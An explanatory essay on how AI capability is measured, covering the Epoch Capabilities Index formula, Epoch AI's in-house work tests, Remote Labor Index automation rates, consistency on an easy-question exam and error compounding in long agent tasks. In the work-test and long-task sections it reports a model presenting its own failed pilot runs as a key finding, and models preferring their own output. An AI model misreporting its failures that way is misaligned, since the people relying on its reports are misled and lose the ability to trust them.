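By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, so the two models could not be told apart by these scores alone.

Epoch AI also gave both models tasks that its own employees do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when people graded the results by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. (This is a different Hong from the one who ran the biology trial.)

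### Merging 41 benchmarks into one score

A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index uses 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from the models that have taken more than one. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

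score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point as capability increases. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 160 and slope 0.1, a model with capability 166 should score 65% and one with capability 174 should score 80%.

Suppose one model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one, both with slope 0.1. The new benchmark is then harder by ln(0.9/0.1)/0.1, or about 22 points. An evaluator can use this difference to compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with one tested only on the new. The real index fits all the models and benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, likens the method to item response theory, which psychologists use to place exam questions and candidates on one scale.

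Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values fix the scale for all other scores. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature.

If two models have the same capability, the formula predicts the same score for both on every benchmark. Real models don't fit this prediction exactly. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. The index is a recording rule like those in the first section, and it can drop differences that were clear in the scores used to calculate it.

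Leads of a point or two also mean little because the scores change as Epoch AI adds data. Lee reports a score of 164 for Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 166.

### Doing Epoch AI's own work

An earlier round of the work tests, published in October 2026, used six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a model's score is the share it meets (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

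A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can take over 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of these pieces if an employee had submitted them, and the requirements that the models met may have been the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style to copy but still designed a graph too cluttered to read easily.

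In the November round, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It had removed a simple chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, no model will ever meet the standard on the remaining tasks.

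The size of the 17-point gap is also uncertain. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval around an average of 17 over 11 tasks would run from about 0 to 34. A different selection of work can also reverse the order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. The tie on the index was a poor guide to which model would do better at Epoch AI, but the graded work doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general.

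### Why one score predicts another

Benchmark scores still predict a lot, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on four kinds of simple question: mathematics and rule-following, reasoning and language, spatial tasks, and vision. Rough estimates from its published scores put the correlations between the four at 0.77 to 0.98. A single factor, the weighted average that best captures the differences between models, accounts for about 90% of the variation, compared with about 25% if the four kinds of score were unrelated.

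These results depend heavily on the range of models. The 18 include small, cheap models that do badly at nearly everything. Among the nine best models, the correlations range from 0.27 to 0.85, and the common factor accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation. Some of the weaker correlation is noise because nine models is a small sample, but a single score is clearly more useful for choosing between a small model and a flagship than between two flagships. The 90% figure is also probably too high for benchmarks in general, since these questions all come from one exam with one format.

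In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined what such a factor represents, using results from a public leaderboard. The dominant factor seemed to stand mostly for model size. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count. When Kearns used a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence the scores, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. This model also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. These results support the warning by Sühr and colleagues that correlated scores need not reflect a single ability.

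The cause affects prediction only if it changes, as when a developer trains a model for one test. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare this to teaching a pupil to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. By Goodhart's law, that test then becomes a worse predictor of scores on other tests.

Merging many benchmarks gives some protection against special training for any one of them. On a benchmark with slope 0.1, special training that lifts a score from 50% to 90% looks like a gain of 22 points in capability. If the index weighted 41 such benchmarks equally, the gain would be only about half a point. Merging doesn't help if the developer trains for something that most of the benchmarks share, such as clear instructions and answers that software can check. In the October work tests, models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding than on open-ended ones that needed judgement. Such training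 would produce this pattern, but open-ended work may just be harder for them.

### Completing freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. This is a much wider channel than a multiple-choice answer, because the evaluators see the whole product a client would receive.

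The first four rates below come from the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic published the last two in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*:

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each | about 50 each |
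| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on the Epoch index in October, so in this case the models that tied on paid work had also tied on benchmarks. The agreement is slightly circular, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the Remote Labor Index as one of the 41 benchmarks in the Epoch index.

Steady progress would produce a jump that looks as sudden as the one to 41.3%. Under the index's formula, each point of capability multiplies the *odds* of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by a constant, so the score climbs slowly at first and fastest around 50%. The odds rose by about 28% a month from October 2025 to Fable 5, a model from June 2026, and by about 30% a month from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and some of the rise comes from the software around the models, which the Center for AI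 Safety improved before it tested Fable 5.

Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which also started very low, rose faster, with their odds growing by roughly 60% a month. The difference may come from the benchmarks themselves rather than from slower improvement at paid work than at mathematics. Epoch AI notes that the same progress takes longer to show on a benchmark with a shallow curve than on one with a steep curve, and a collection that mixes animation with data analysis might well have a shallow curve. On both benchmarks, a low score in 2025 was a bad guide to what models could do a year later.

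An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't let a client hand over 41.3% of the projects without looking, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the AI will do well. Suppose the client always tries the AI first, someone checks the result, and a professional redoes the failures from scratch. If checking takes a share c of the time that the project would take a professional, and the AI succeeds with probability p, the human time needed is

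c + (1 − p)

If checking takes 10% of the original human time (c = 10%), an AI that succeeds on 2.5% of projects raises the human time to 107.5% of what it was, while one that succeeds on 41.3% cuts it to about 69%. The AI saves human time only when its success rate exceeds c, so its usefulness can change quite abruptly while its ability improves gradually.

### Getting easy questions right every time

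A benchmark score usually records how often a model is right on one try, but many users need it to be right every time they ask. Kelly and colleagues built their exam to measure this consistency. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The final version has 136 such questions, each with three close variants, for a total of 544 prompts. Each model answered every prompt six times. From these answers, they calculated how often a model would get a question and all its variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

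The last column shows what 16 independent tries would give at each model's single-try rate:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
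| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time. On this stricter measure, Fable 5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and refusals explain only a little of the gap. The two models tied on the Epoch index, and Fable 5.2 did better on the graded work.

All six models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because their mistakes cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of prompts correctly four times out of four and would fail about 2% all four times, so asking it again after a mistake is little use. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong and half from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

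Three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text tasks. When Kelly and colleagues turned down Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency fell by 42 points in mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 in vision.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model from a test panel had got wrong, though most of the 18 models came out later. The exam also can't show that models are less reliable than people. Four people answered each original question once, without a calculator or other tools, and were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Even that figure is inflated, because the researchers had discarded every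 question that fewer than three of the four solved. On the full set of candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers didn't give people the variants or ask them the same question four times.

People and models also struggled with different types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A single scale of capability can't represent this, because under the index's formula whoever has the higher capability should score higher on every test.

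### Long tasks

Consistency matters most in long work, where one mistake can spoil the result. The chances of getting each step right multiply, as they do for the statements in a virology question. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time (0.98^50). At 99% per step, it does so about 61% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right. A difference of about two points, which hardly shows on a short benchmark, can therefore determine whether an agent is useful for a long project.

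This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If errors cluster as they do in *Humanity's First Exam*, an agent might handle 98% of *kinds* of step perfectly and always fail at the other 2%. It would then succeed 98% of the time on a task that repeats one kind of step 50 times, but 36% of the time, as before, on a task with 50 unrelated kinds of step.

Agents can also correct their errors, whereas an exam question gives them one chance. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If it fixes 80% of its mistakes, an error rate of 2% per step falls to 0.4%, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Some mistakes also don't affect the final result.

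But an agent can only repair a mistake it notices. Crashing code is hard to miss, but a cluttered graph produces no error message. In the pilot experiment, more than a fifth of the runs returned nothing. This was evidence that GPT-6 Astra had made a mistake, but it reported the empty runs as a finding. Hong found that the November models prefer their own work, which would make such mistakes harder for them to catch, since an agent that thinks its draft is better than a professional's has little reason to revise it.
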